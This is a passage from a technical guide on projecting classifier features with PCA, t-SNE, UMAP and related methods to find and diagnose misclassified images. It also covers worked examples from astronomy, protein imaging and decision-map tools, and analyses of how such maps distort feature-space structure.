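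A technique called early exaggeration also helps. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p_ij by 4 during the first 50 of 1,000 steps. This produces tight groups with empty space between them, so the groups can move past one another to better positions.

If several runs use the same images and perplexity, the analyst can display the one whose final L is lowest. Van der Maaten and Hinton see little harm in picking the best of several runs, because the aim is to see structure in the data at hand. For error diagnosis, the choice should depend only on L, because picking the run in which the misclassified images form the neatest groups would select for the pattern under investigation.

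### UMAP

UMAP builds a network of links between neighbours and then arranges the network on the plane. The main setting is k, the number of neighbours per image. Let d_ij be the distance between z_i and z_j, and ρ_i the distance from image i to its nearest neighbour (ignoring exact duplicates). The link from i to each of its k neighbours has the weight

v_{j|i} = exp(−max(0, d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i).

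UMAP chooses the scale σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. This σ_i is a different quantity from the σ_i in t-SNE, but both adapt to the local density.

The three images from the t-SNE example have unsquared distances of 1, 1.41 and 2. With k = 3, ρ_i is 1, the weights must add up to 1.58, and σ_i is therefore 0.51. This gives weights of 1, 0.44 and 0.14. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. So even an image that resembles nothing else in the dataset has one link with a weight of 1, and UMAP may place it at the edge of a group it doesn't belong to.

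Image i may be a close neighbour of j by j's scale but not by its own. UMAP combines the two weights into

v_ij = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} − v_{j|i} v_{i|j}.

For example, weights of 0.44 and 0.14 combine to 0.52. On the map, the strength of the link between two points is

Φ_ij = 1 / (1 + a |y_i − y_j|^{2b}).

The constants a and b follow from a second setting, the minimum distance. UMAP fits them so that Φ_ij stays close to 1 up to that distance and then falls off roughly exponentially. The positions should minimise the cross-entropy

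L = −Σ_{i,j} [v_ij log Φ_ij + (1 − v_ij) log(1 − Φ_ij)].

The first term pulls linked images together, and the second pushes unlinked images apart.

Calculating the push between every pair of points would be slow, so the software pulls linked points together and, after each pull, pushes one of the two away from a few randomly chosen points. Draganov and Dohn point out that these shortcuts change the objective considerably, and that researchers took several years to establish what UMAP minimises in practice. The formula above is therefore the intended objective and only approximates the actual one.

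Small changes to the data can also have large effects on the map. In one example by Draganov and Dohn, the data formed a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. Adding 10 or 20 points on the sheet changed the UMAP map substantially and left the PCA map unchanged.

UMAP usually starts from a spectral layout, computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network of links. The result is more stable than with a random start, but the random pushes still differ between seeds.

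A small k preserves fine detail but loses the overall arrangement, and a large k does the reverse. *UMAP* demonstrates the risk of a small k by mapping points drawn uniformly at random from a cube of colours. The cube contains no groups, but with few neighbours the map showed structure that came from chance gaps and clumps in the sample. Feature vectors also contain such clumps, and a few misclassified images in one of them would look like an error cluster.

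The minimum distance mainly affects how the map looks. A low value packs similar images tightly, and a higher one spreads them out so that they do not overlap. An error cluster should not appear or disappear when only this setting changes.

In Zhang and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST comparison, PCA took about one second, UMAP 14 and t-SNE 221, including the classification afterwards. The original t-SNE compares every pair of images, which makes it impractical beyond about 10,000 images. Van der Maaten and Hinton therefore plotted only 6,000 of 60,000 digits, but calculated their affinities from random walks between neighbours in the whole set. Faster approximations now exist.

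### Placing new images on an existing map

An analyst who suspects that the classifier misclassifies cats in kennels will want to collect more such pictures and check whether they fall in the error cluster. This requires adding images to the map without moving the existing points.

To add a new image to an existing PCA map, the analyst subtracts the old mean from the image's feature vector and projects the result onto the old directions. UMAP finds the new image's nearest neighbours among the images already on the map and places it in relation to them. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) also describes parametric UMAP, which trains a neural network to compute an image's position from its feature vector.

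Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing new images on an existing map. The usual solution is to run it again on the old and new images together, which can rearrange the whole map. Zhang and colleagues did this with their training and test pictures. They report a nearest-neighbour error of 9% on the training pictures and 50% on the test pictures, and suggest that the missing rule caused the difference. But a joint run treats both sets alike, so the missing rule does not explain the difference, and the 50% error is weak evidence against t-SNE.

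Ding and colleagues developed scvis to combine t-SNE's emphasis on neighbours with a reusable rule. They designed it for measurements of gene activity in single cells, but it accepts any list of numbers, including feature vectors. It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The first takes a feature vector z_i and outputs the centre and spread of a small cloud of possible positions on the map, written q(y | z_i). The second takes a position y from that cloud and outputs a probability distribution over feature vectors, p(z | y). For each image, training increases

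ELBO_i = E_q[log p(z_i | y)] − KL(q(y | z_i) ‖ p(y)).

Here E_q is the average over positions drawn from the cloud. The first term is high when the second network can recover the original features from the position. The second term measures how much the cloud differs from p(y), a standard bell curve around the centre of the map, and keeps the positions from spreading without limit. ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound", so called because the quantity never exceeds the log of the probability that the model assigns to z_i.

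Recovering the features already tends to give similar inputs similar positions. To strengthen this tendency, scvis adds t-SNE's objective, calculated on the map positions, as a further penalty. The computation for this penalty grows with the square of the number of points, so Ding and colleagues calculated it within batches of 512 cells, after reducing the gene data to 100 dimensions with PCA. Because the batch size is fixed, the best perplexity depends less on the size of the dataset, and scvis handled the 22,000 artificial points with the same perplexity as the 2,200.

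After training, the first network can place new data on the map directly. Ding and colleagues trained scvis on the 2,200 points, then used it to place 22,000 new ones. A classifier that assigned each new point to a cluster by its five nearest neighbours on the map was right for 98.1% of them in the median run. On the original 2,200 points, scvis also left the outliers scattered around the clusters, whereas t-SNE gathered them into compact groups that looked like clusters.

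Another advantage of scvis is that it gives each point a log-likelihood, which measures how well the model accounts for that point. Ding and colleagues trained scvis on a dataset made up mainly of one family of retinal cells, then placed cells from the whole retina on the map. Cell types absent from the first dataset had the lowest log-likelihoods. Some landed beside or on top of a familiar type, where their position alone would have been misleading. A picture of a chinchilla, which has no ImageNet class, might likewise land among the hamsters, and a low log-likelihood would be a reason to look at it. The tests used artificial data and cell measurements, so it is still unclear how well the score works for image features.

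### Projections that use the labels

PCA, t-SNE and ordinary UMAP compute positions without the labels. In supervised UMAP, the labels change the map itself.

For class labels, supervised UMAP keeps the weight of a link if both images have the same label. If the labels differ, it multiplies the weight by e^{−f}, where

f = 2.5 / (1 − α).

The setting α lies between 0 and 1 and controls how strongly the labels influence the map. At α = 0, a link between images with different labels keeps 8% of its weight, and at α = 0.5 it keeps 0.7%. At α = 1, f is infinite and the link disappears.

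Suppose an image of a dog is labelled "cat", but its features place it among other dogs. With k = 15, the weights of its links add up to log₂ 15, or 3.9. Say fourteen of its neighbours are labelled "dog", with a combined weight of 3.7, and one is labelled "cat", with a weight of 0.2. An unsupervised map places the image among the dogs, where its colour stands out. At α = 0.5, the combined weight of the fourteen dogs falls to 0.025. The link to the single cat is now eight times as strong as the other links combined, and it pulls the image towards the cats. The image's point then has the same colour as those around it, so the label error is no longer visible.

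The same thing happens when the label is right and the classifier is wrong. Supervised UMAP pulls an image of a cat with dog-like features back among the cats, although the final layer classifies it as a dog. This hides some of the errors the analyst is looking for. Others remain visible because an image with no neighbours of its own label has no strong link to its labelled class.

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues indicates how large the effect can be. They fitted each map to Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, placed the 10,000 test pictures on the UMAP and PCA maps without using their labels, and classified both sets by their nearest neighbours. These are the errors of the nearest-neighbour method, and the inputs were pixels rather than hidden features:

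| Input to the nearest-neighbour method | Error on training pictures | Error on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| Unsupervised UMAP map | 14.5% | 24.7% |
| Supervised UMAP map | 1.8% | 16.2% |

Part of the gap in each row arises because the nearest-neighbour method had already used the training pictures' labels. Supervised UMAP makes the gap much wider. About 4,800 training pictures appear to belong to a class other than their recorded one when judged by their pixel neighbours, but only about 1,100 do on the supervised map. An analyst looking for points of the wrong colour would therefore have far fewer to find, even though the pictures and their labels are the same.

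With only two numbers per image, supervised UMAP classified new images almost as well as all 784 pixels did, and much better than unsupervised UMAP (test column). Zhang and colleagues conclude that it works well for classification. However, a map that predicts the class of new images well can still misrepresent the images used to build it.

The gap was even wider in their simulated two-class data, where only 10 of the 500 features influenced the class. On the supervised map, the error was 3% to 4% on the training points and 28% to 45% on new ones. When the error on new points was near 45%, their neighbours on the map predicted their class little better than chance, even though the training map showed two well-separated classes.

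If the analyst passes image labels to the projection, the map will depend on them, even when the images were held out from the classifier's training. An analyst who wants a supervised map can fit it to one labelled set, place a different set on it without labels, and then colour the new points. The predicted classes should not go into the projection either, since supervised UMAP would pull each misclassified image towards its wrongly predicted class.

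### A default recipe

The following steps are a reasonable starting point for a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of held-out images, though no setting is best for every dataset.

1. Take the feature vectors from the penultimate layer and leave out the labels and predictions. Use these only to colour and mark the points afterwards, so that a disagreement cannot influence a position.

2. Reduce the vectors with PCA to about 50 dimensions, or to at least one fewer than the number of classes if that is more. This speeds up the neighbour search and removes some noise, while the lower limit protects the differences between classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes the saving is small, and it is simpler to keep all the features. A rare group may differ from its class in a direction with little variance, so an important finding should also hold up without this step.

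3. Plot the first two PCA directions and note their share of the variance. This map takes seconds and does not depend on a seed. It can reveal extreme outliers or a split between two sources of images before the other methods rearrange the points.

4. Run t-SNE with a perplexity of 30, early exaggeration and a start from the shrunken PCA coordinates. Repeat it with perplexities of 10 and 50, because the size of an error cluster is unknown in advance. The low value favours small groups, and the high one is less likely to break up large ones.

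5. Repeat the run at a perplexity of 30 with five random starts, and record the seeds. A fixed seed makes one map reproducible but gives no information about whether another seed would produce the same groups. Give priority to errors that stay together in most runs, and ignore differences in where the groups lie relative to one another.

6. Run UMAP with 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1, then with 50 neighbours, using several seeds for each. The smaller number can separate small groups, and the larger one helps to expose groups that came from sampling noise. A minimum distance of 0.1 keeps groups compact but usually leaves enough space to select single images. Save the fitted UMAP model so that new images can go on the same map.

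## Locating misclassified images on the map

An analyst inspects the map mostly by switching the colours to show the recorded label, the predicted class or the probability of that prediction, while the points stay in place.

### Colouring the points and opening the images

The analyst first colours the points by recorded label to see where each class lies, which classes overlap and which points differ from their neighbours. The analyst then recolours the same points by predicted class. Suppose a point labelled "cat" lies among points labelled "dog". If it changes to the dog colour, the classifier has misclassified the image as "dog". If it keeps the cat colour, the prediction agrees with the label. In that case, the map has probably lost a difference that the final layer still uses, which is a reason to distrust the map in that area.

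The third colouring shows confidence, either as the probability of the predicted class or as the gap between the two highest probabilities. It separates near misses, such as the invented cat with a dog probability of 0.60, from confident errors, such as the image with 0.97. Confident errors are worth inspecting first because a near tie between two classes cannot explain them.

The errors need their own symbol, such as a cross, drawn on top of the other points. Otherwise, whether they are visible depends on which points the software draws last. *ShapDBM* (2026) compares a scatter plot of images of digits with a decision map, which assigns a predicted class to every pixel of the plot. One class appeared in two zones on the scatter plot but in three on the decision map, for light, grey and dark digits. The paper attributes such differences mainly to overlapping points and an arbitrary drawing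 order. Small or transparent points reduce the problem. With hundreds of classes, no set of colours is distinct enough, so it is better to colour a few classes and leave the rest grey.

Next the analyst selects a group of points, usually by drawing a loop around them, and opens the images with their labels, predictions and probabilities. These should include the correctly classified images in the loop. If, for example, the misclassified cats are all in kennels but the correctly classified cats beside them are too, kennels cannot be the whole explanation. Anyone judging whether a label fits should look at the image before seeing the label or the prediction, since either could bias them.

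### What the common patterns can mean

| Pattern | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A lone error deep inside another class | Wrong label; several objects in the picture; an object that belongs to no class on the list; a misplaced point | View the picture beside its nearest neighbours in the original features |
| Errors along the border between two classes | Similar or overlapping classes; blurred or uninformative pictures | Compare the two highest class scores, and ask people to label the pictures independently |
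| A separate island of errors | An unusual kind of image; a misleading cue that the images share; a batch of wrong labels; near-duplicates | View the island's correctly classified images too, and compare source, date and annotator |
| Errors scattered evenly | Randomly wrong labels; many unrelated causes; features that lack the relevant property | Relabel a random sample of the errors, and map the images with another layer or an outside model |

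When a lone misclassified image labelled "cat" appears among dogs on the map, its nearest neighbours in the original feature space show whether the projection placed it correctly. If they are mostly cats, the projection put the point in the wrong place. If they are mostly dogs, the label is probably wrong when the picture shows a dog, but when it shows a cat, the network has computed dog-like features for it.

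Near a border between classes, the class scores are a better guide than distance on the map, because the visible border only approximates the classifier's boundary in feature space. Independent labels then help separate ambiguous pictures from classifier weaknesses. If people also disagree about whether a picture shows a kuvasz or a Great Pyrenees, a better classifier may not help, but if they consistently choose the recorded breed, the classifier is missing something that people can see.

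An island may look more important than it is because it contains near-duplicates. Twenty-five nearly identical frames from one video are closer to one error than to twenty-five, and removing duplicates before counting prevents this overstatement. The projection can also create an island that is not a real cluster.

### Counting the errors in a selected region

A dark patch of error marks may simply be a place where the map has many points. Rates are therefore more useful than counts. Suppose a map shows 1,000 held-out images, 60 of them misclassified, and the analyst draws a loop around 30 points and finds 25 errors inside. The local error rate is

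25 / 30 = 83%, against 60 / 1,000 = 6% overall.

The loop contains 3% of the images and 42% of the errors. Outside it, the classifier misclassifies 35 of 970 images, or 3.6%. If errors were spread at random, 30 images would contain an average of 30 × 0.06 = 1.8 errors, and the probability of 25 or more would be about 10⁻²⁸.

That probability does not apply to a region that the analyst chose because it was full of errors. If the map is divided in advance into 33 regions of about 30 images each, and the 60 errors are scattered at random, then on average about five regions will have no errors and one will have five or more. The chance that at least one region has six or more, over three times the expected number, is about 20%. An analyst who can draw a loop anywhere and bend it around the crosses can choose from far more than 33 regions, so even a random scatter will usually contain a patch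 that looks like an error cluster.

Twenty-five errors in 30 images are far too many for that explanation, but the 83% error rate is still unreliable. The analyst drew the loop to include errors and exclude correct predictions, which raises the rate. Random scatter was also an unrealistic comparison, because errors on similar images tend to lie close together even when the images share no property that can be described.

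To test the region on new data, the analyst fixes the loop, places another 1,000 held-out images on the map with the saved UMAP model, and only then compares predictions with labels. Say that 28 new images fall inside the loop and the classifier misclassifies 17 of them, a rate of 61% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 76%. This is lower than 83% but still far above 6%, so the weakness in that region is real, whatever its cause. If no further images are available, the analyst can split the original set in half before looking at any errors, then use one half to find regions and the other to test them.

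### Supernova candidates

Astronomers find supernovae by subtracting an older reference image of the sky from a new one and looking for changes. Most detections are bogus and come from noise, cosmic rays, detector defects or imperfect subtraction. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate bogus detections from real transients, meaning supernovae and other objects that change in brightness. Its input is a 30-by-30-pixel cutout from the subtracted image and the matching cutout from the reference.

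The team trained the classifier without human labels. They inserted artificial supernovae into telescope images and labelled those "transient", then labelled all the telescope's own detections "bogus", although some were real. A "false positive" under these training labels may therefore be a genuine supernova. To get better labels for testing, the researchers inspected how the brightness of 342 objects changed over time and kept the 306 they could classify. These 306 objects had been detected 4,820 times in total, and each detection was one test image.

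The researchers used UMAP to project the features from the last hidden layer. They tried 20 combinations of neighbour count and minimum distance and chose one by how well it spread out the points, a rule they describe as a visual aid and not a measure of quality. One version of the map shows the four cells of the confusion matrix, which are correctly classified transients, correctly classified bogus detections and the two kinds of error. Other versions show the signal-to-noise ratio (how far a detection stands out from the noise) and the uncertainty of the prediction. To measure uncertainty, they ran two jointly trained networks repeatedly with random parts switched off and calculated how much the probabilities varied.

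Transients and bogus detections formed two broad regions. Most errors were near the border between them, where uncertainty was also highest. The bogus region contained groups with different causes. One group consisted of dipoles, the pairs of bright and dark spots that appear when two images are slightly misaligned.

Uninformative images probably explain many of the border errors. A label applies to an object's whole history, but the classifier receives one detection at a time. A fading supernova may leave almost no trace in a single cutout. The classifier was right on 89% of all supernova detections but only 75% of those more than 50 days from peak brightness. When the team took a majority vote over each object's detections, 304 of the 306 objects got the correct class.

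Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that faintness alone does not explain the misclassifications. Among correctly identified transients, uncertainty rose as the signal-to-noise ratio fell, with a rank correlation of −0.55, but for both kinds of error the correlation was close to zero. However, these correlations describe how uncertainty varies among the errors, so comparing the error rates of faint and bright detections would test the explanation more directly.

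The map is weaker evidence than these figures. The team did not count how many errors lay near the border. They placed the example cutouts on the published map by hand, so the cutouts' positions are approximate. The features come from only one of the two networks, while the uncertainty comes from both. The researchers present the map as a qualitative complement to their measurements.

### Proteins in the wrong cluster

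The Human Protein Atlas is a collection of microscope images that show where in a cell each protein is found. In *Analysis of the Human Protein Atlas Image Classification competition*, Ouyang, Winsnes and colleagues (2019) describe a contest to predict these locations from 28 classes, with one to six correct labels per image. After the contest, they took 1,024 features per image from the penultimate layer of the winning team's classification network and projected them with UMAP, using 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1. The map covers the contest's training images and the atlas's public collection of about 78,000 images. Colours show the annotated location, with grey for images that have several.

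The protein suppressor of cytokine signaling 3 had the label "cytosol", the fluid that fills the cell, but its point lay in the cluster for the centrosome, a small structure that organises the cell's internal fibres. The researchers opened the image and found the protein in the cytoplasm and, in some cells, also concentrated around the centrosome, so the label was incomplete but not plainly wrong.

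Grey points often lay between clusters. For example, utrophin occurs in both the cell's outer membrane and its nucleus, and its image fell between the clusters for those two locations. When each image has only one label, an image between two clusters might count as an error, like ImageNet's photograph of an ox and a barn.

The protein map colours points by annotation and does not mark wrong predictions, so it can reveal doubtful labels but not the classifier's error rate in any region. It also includes the network's training images, so other faulty labels may be hidden inside the clusters that match them. Ouyang and colleagues give this one protein as an example and do not report how many out-of-place points had faulty labels.

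### Decision regions behind the points

A scatter plot shows predictions only where there are images. The space between the points is blank, so an analyst cannot tell whether a lone error belongs to a large region of wrong predictions or a tiny one. DeepView, which Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, introduced, colours this space in four steps:

1. Calculate distances between images that take the classifier's predictions into account, and use UMAP to arrange the images on a plane.
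2. Lay a fine grid over the map and construct an artificial image for each grid position.
3. Run the classifier on every artificial image.
4. Colour the background by predicted class, with stronger colour where the prediction is more certain.

To measure the distance between images x and y, DeepView blends one gradually into the other along a straight line, p_0 = x, p_1, …, p_n = y, and adds up the changes:

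d(x, y) ≈ Σ_i [(1 − λ) D(f(p_{i−1}), f(p_i)) + λ |p_{i−1} − p_i|].

f(p) is the list of class probabilities for an image, and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows the more they differ. The terms with λ add up to λ times the ordinary pixel distance between the two images. The other terms measure how much the prediction changes from one image to the other along the way. Two cat images are therefore further apart if the classifier predicts "dog" for some of the blends between them than if it predicts "cat" throughout. Schulz and colleagues set λ to 0.65.

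The artificial image for a map position y is a weighted average,

s(y) = Σ_i a_i(y) θ_i.

The weights a_i(y) add up to 1 and tend to be largest for points close to y. DeepView fits the pictures θ_i so that the position of a real image maps back to approximately the same image.

Schulz and colleagues used DeepView to map 300 CIFAR-10 test images for a network with 91.7% test accuracy. They then guessed the network's prediction for each image from its five nearest neighbours on the map, and were right for 96.3% of the images, compared with 18.3% on a UMAP map of pixel distances. The comparison favours DeepView because its distances, unlike pixel distances, incorporate the network's predictions. A map of the penultimate-layer features would have been a stronger baseline.

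The background is less accurate than the positions. At the points used to fit it, the classifier made the same prediction for the artificial image as for the real one in 99.5% of cases. For images left out of the fit, this fell to 83.3%, so the background colour did not match the prediction for about one in six. On Fashion-MNIST, the two figures were 98.6% and 95.0%.

The team also added an adversarial example, an image altered by small pixel changes to mislead the network. The image, of a ship, landed in a small patch of another class surrounded by the ship region. Several artificial images nearby still looked like ships, but the network's prediction switched from "ship" to "car" and back. An ordinary scatter plot would have shown one point of the wrong colour but not the patch around it.

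In another test, the researchers planted a backdoor in a Fashion-MNIST classifier by adding a small pattern to some training images of one class and changing their labels to another. The network still reached 90% accuracy on clean images, so the backdoor was hard to detect from overall accuracy. On a map of 600 test images, 20 of them with the pattern, some bags lay unexpectedly close to trousers. The artificial images from that area showed bags with a mark in the top right corner, which the network classified as trousers. The test shows that the map can display a backdoor, but because the researchers knew what they had planted, it doesn't show whether an analyst without that knowledge would find it.

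DeepView has some drawbacks for diagnosing errors. It tends to pull a misclassified image towards its predicted class, as supervised UMAP would if it used the predictions. The background is only a two-dimensional surface of artificial images in a space of 3,072 pixel values, so a point's distance from a coloured border may differ greatly from its distance to the classifier's real boundary. Calculating the distances for the 600 images took about 90 seconds, and the computation grows with the square of the number of images, so 6,000 would take about two and a half hours. *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* compared DeepView with two other methods for drawing decision regions and found that none was consistently best.

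### A graph of predictions

On a scatter plot, two points can be side by side without being neighbours among the features. The network of small groups in which Liu and colleagues found the seven mislabelled cars avoids this problem by drawing links explicitly. They call it a Reeb network, after a construction from topology, the mathematical study of shape and connection. For images, they build it as follows:

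1. Link each image to its five nearest neighbours, using the cosine similarity of the feature vectors.
2. Smooth the class probabilities by repeatedly mixing each image's own values with the average of its neighbours' values.
3. Take a connected set of images and find the class whose smoothed probability varies most within it. Divide the range of that probability in half, with a slight overlap, so that images near the middle belong to both halves.
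4. Separate each half into its connected pieces and repeat the splitting until the pieces contain no more than about 25 images or their probabilities hardly vary.
5. Merge very small pieces with their closest neighbours. Draw each remaining piece as a dot, and link two dots if they share an image.
6. Add a few weaker links to join isolated groups of dots to the rest.

Each dot is a small pie chart of the classes predicted for the images in it. A mixed pie, or a link between dots of different colours, shows where the classifier predicts different classes for similar images.

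The same network gives an estimate of which predictions are wrong, without using the labels of the images under test. Each training image starts with a score of 1 for its recorded class and 0 for the others, and the scores then spread along the links for 10 or 20 steps. If S_i(c) is the share of image i's final score that belongs to class c, the estimated error is

e_i = 1 − S_i(predicted class).

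Suppose the classifier predicts "gas pump" for an image, but the image gets 80% of its score from training images labelled "cassette player" and 20% from those labelled "gas pump". The image's estimated error is then 0.8, even if the classifier gives "gas pump" a high probability.

Liu and colleagues evaluated these estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct prediction. On 1,000 artificial points arranged in a spiral, the estimates had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the classifier's own uncertainty.

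Chest X-rays were a harder test. A program had extracted the recorded labels from radiologists' reports, and experts had supplied better labels for 810 test images. The experts judged that 222 of the 810 recorded labels were wrong about whether the X-ray was normal. The team flagged a recorded label when the prediction's error, calculated from that label, differed by more than 0.5 from the network's estimate of the error. Of the 265 labels they flagged, 138 were wrong, nearly twice the 73 or so that a manual review of 265 randomly chosen labels would have found. However, the method missed 84 wrong labels, and almost half of those it flagged were correct. Ranking images by the classifier's probability for the recorded label did worse, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.75 for the team's method.

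Users can also compare two classifiers on the graph. Liu and colleagues combined the predictions of ResNet-50 and AlexNet for 1.3 million ImageNet images, which took about seven hours. For screwdrivers, both classifiers did well on some groups of images, but AlexNet often failed on others where only part of the tool was visible or the background was slightly complex, while ResNet-50 remained accurate. Such differences may indicate systematic errors in AlexNet.

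On four datasets, building and drawing the graph was 2 to 15 times faster than t-SNE and 2 to 8 times faster than UMAP. The team compared the pictures by eye but did not test whether analysts find more errors with the graph. The graph's eight settings also need some tuning. For example, different classes merge if the maximum size of a piece is too large, and there are too many dots to inspect if it is too small. The error estimates also depend on the training labels, so wrong predictions can get a low estimated error if the classifier has learned a common labelling mistake.

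## Checking whether the map is faithful to the features

Circling a patch of errors selects points on the two-dimensional map, but the classifier computes its scores from the feature vectors. A pattern on the map therefore matters only if it is also present in the feature vectors. Distortion is any difference between the neighbourhoods or distances on the map and those among the feature vectors.

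Distortion in the map can create false error clusters or hide real ones. False neighbours are images that lie side by side on the map although their features are far apart, and a few of them can make unrelated errors look like a group. Lost neighbours are images with similar features that end up apart on the map, so a real error cluster may split. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof that any projection to a small fixed number of dimensions misrepresents the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets. An analyst needs to know which patterns projection tends to preserve and how to check a particular one.

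### Wide gaps from weak clusters

t-SNE's affinities depend only on the differences between squared distances, because a constant C added to all of them cancels when t-SNE divides by the sum:

exp(−(d_j² + C) / 2σ²) / Σ_m exp(−(d_m² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−d_j² / 2σ²) / Σ_m exp(−d_m² / 2σ²).

The perplexity also stays the same, so t-SNE chooses the same σ. But the distances can change a lot. In the three-distance example, adding 10 to the squared distances 1, 2 and 4 changes the distances from 1, 1.41 and 2 to 3.32, 3.46 and 3.74. The farthest image was twice as far away as the nearest, and now it is only 13% farther.

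If the same constant C is added to the squared distance between every pair of images, the affinities don't change, and t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible maps. Bergam and colleagues prove that a dataset with these larger distances always exists. One way to build it is to give each image an extra feature of its own, set to √(C/2) for that image and zero for all others, which increases every squared distance by C. Independent noise spread over many features has nearly the same effect. When the team drew points from two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the t-SNE map still showed two groups.

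To measure how strong a cluster is, the researchers use the silhouette score. For image i, let a_i be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b_i its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Then

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i).

A score near 1 means a tight, well-separated cluster, and a score near 0 means almost no separation. If a_i is 1 and b_i is 2, the smallest and largest distances in the example, the score is 0.5. Adding 10 to both squared distances lowers it to 0.11.

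The general theorem applies to any clustered dataset with a well-defined silhouette score. For any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose average silhouette score is that fraction of the original's and whose possible t-SNE maps are the same at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score close to 0. The team demonstrated this with gene measurements from 2,638 cells. They built an impostor dataset in which the distances between points were almost equal, and its t-SNE map was hard to tell from the original dataset's map. The clusters changed position in the UMAP maps but were clear for both datasets.

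A wide gap on the map around an island of misclassified cats is not evidence that the network computes very different features for them, but this can be checked by computing the island's silhouette score in the original features.

Adding a constant to all squared distances, as the theorem does, preserves the order of each image's neighbours. Every cell in the impostor dataset had the same neighbours in the same order as before. The groups on the impostor's map did exist in its features, but they were much weaker than the gaps suggested. The theorem also proves that impostors exist but does not show that they are common. The exact construction can need almost as many dimensions as there are images, and the real data in the experiments came from cells, news articles and financial transactions, not from image classifiers.

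Neighbour order is unreliable, though, when all distances are nearly equal. A companion theorem shows that, for any two maps t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets that produce those maps and whose squared distances are as close to each other as one likes. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances among 200 equally spaced points by at most 1% and got very different maps from both t-SNE and UMAP. An analyst can check for this by dividing each image's distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour by its median distance to all images. If the ratio is close to 1 for most images, a little noise could reorder the neighbours.

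### Remote images and hubs

An image unlike anything else in the dataset should stand alone on the map, but t-SNE tends to prevent this. Each image's affinities to the others are scaled to add up to 1, so even a remote image always keeps some minimum attraction to them. Because affinity on the map falls with distance, this attraction would pull the image's point back if it moved too far out.

Bergam and colleagues derive a limit from this argument. They take the widest empty strip that separates one point from all the others and divide its width by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if that diameter is less than 1). On a finished t-SNE map with many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, whatever it was in the features. In their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions,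 whereas t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP also hides outliers, but it tends to place them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE leaves them near the edge.

The analyst can check whether an image like the chinchilla among the hamsters is such an outlier by comparing its distance to its nearest neighbour in feature space with the same distance for ordinary hamster images.

A single badly placed image can also spoil a t-SNE map. The team drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups. They then added one point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, independent points lie about 1.4 times as far from one another as from their mean, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most others. The t-SNE map no longer showed the two groups, while the PCA map hardly changed. One such point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shape of its clusters.

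The researchers chose these positions to damage the map, so ordinary datasets may rarely contain anything as harmful. An analyst can still easily check for hubs by counting how often each image appears among the ten nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is ten, so if one image has a count in the hundreds, the analyst should recompute the map without it.

### Why images between two classes end up in one of them

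A faithful map would place a picture with features halfway between cats and dogs between the two groups. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, explain why t-SNE often fails to do this. They first supply the rule that t-SNE lacks for placing a new image, by keeping every existing point fixed and adding a single image with the feature vector z:

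f(z) = the position y that minimises L(y; z),

where L(y; z) is the part of the t-SNE objective that involves the new point. They call f the leave-one-out map. It is a good approximation only when one extra image hardly moves the others. The team checked this with 1,000 to 5,000 feature vectors from CIFAR-10 images, and the change came to about 4% of the overall size of the map. The point at the mean in the experiment by Bergam and colleagues is a case where the assumption fails.

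Liu, Ma and Zhong then generated 500 points from two overlapping groups and moved an extra point in small steps along the line between the two centres. Its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way along. Near the halfway point, the objective has a minimum at each cluster and none in between.

The mathematics is simple when the two groups are equally large and far apart. Put their centres on the map at θ and −θ, and let the new image's similarities to the two groups be in the ratio 1 + ε to 1 − ε. Near the midpoint, the force on the new point is, up to a constant factor,

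y_∥ − y_⊥ + εθ,

where y_∥ is the part of y along the line between the clusters and y_⊥ the part at right angles to it. The minus sign means that the force pulls the point onto the line. The plus sign in front of y_∥ means that any small step towards one cluster leads to a further push the same way. With a tiny positive ε the point goes to one cluster, and with a tiny negative ε to the other.

The researchers call this jump an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity because it makes overlapping groups look cleanly separate. They also describe a fracture-inducing discontinuity, which occurs when perplexity is too low. The objective then has many small local minima where points get stuck, and data without clusters break into fragments. A perplexity of 5 produced such fragments in the two overlapping groups.

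The first effect also occurred with real images. Liu, Ma and Zhong computed features for CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 and mapped them with t-SNE. Ambiguous images, for which the network spread its probability over several classes, were still placed in well-separated clusters. On such a map, the invented cat with a dog probability of 0.60 may seem to belong clearly to the dog cluster, which is another reason to judge confidence from the class scores.

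### Scores for unreliable points

Liu, Ma and Zhong propose one score for each discontinuity. The perturbation score is the distance a point moves on the map when its feature vector changes by a moderate amount λ:

perturbation_i = max_e |f_i(z_i + λe) − y_i|.

Here f_i is the leave-one-out map for image i with all other points fixed, and e runs over the first three PCA directions and their opposites. A high score means the image could almost as easily have landed elsewhere on the map.

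The singularity score concerns much smaller changes. Let H_i be the table of second derivatives of the objective with respect to y_i, which describes how steeply the objective rises around the point. Then

singularity_i = 1 / (smallest eigenvalue of H_i).

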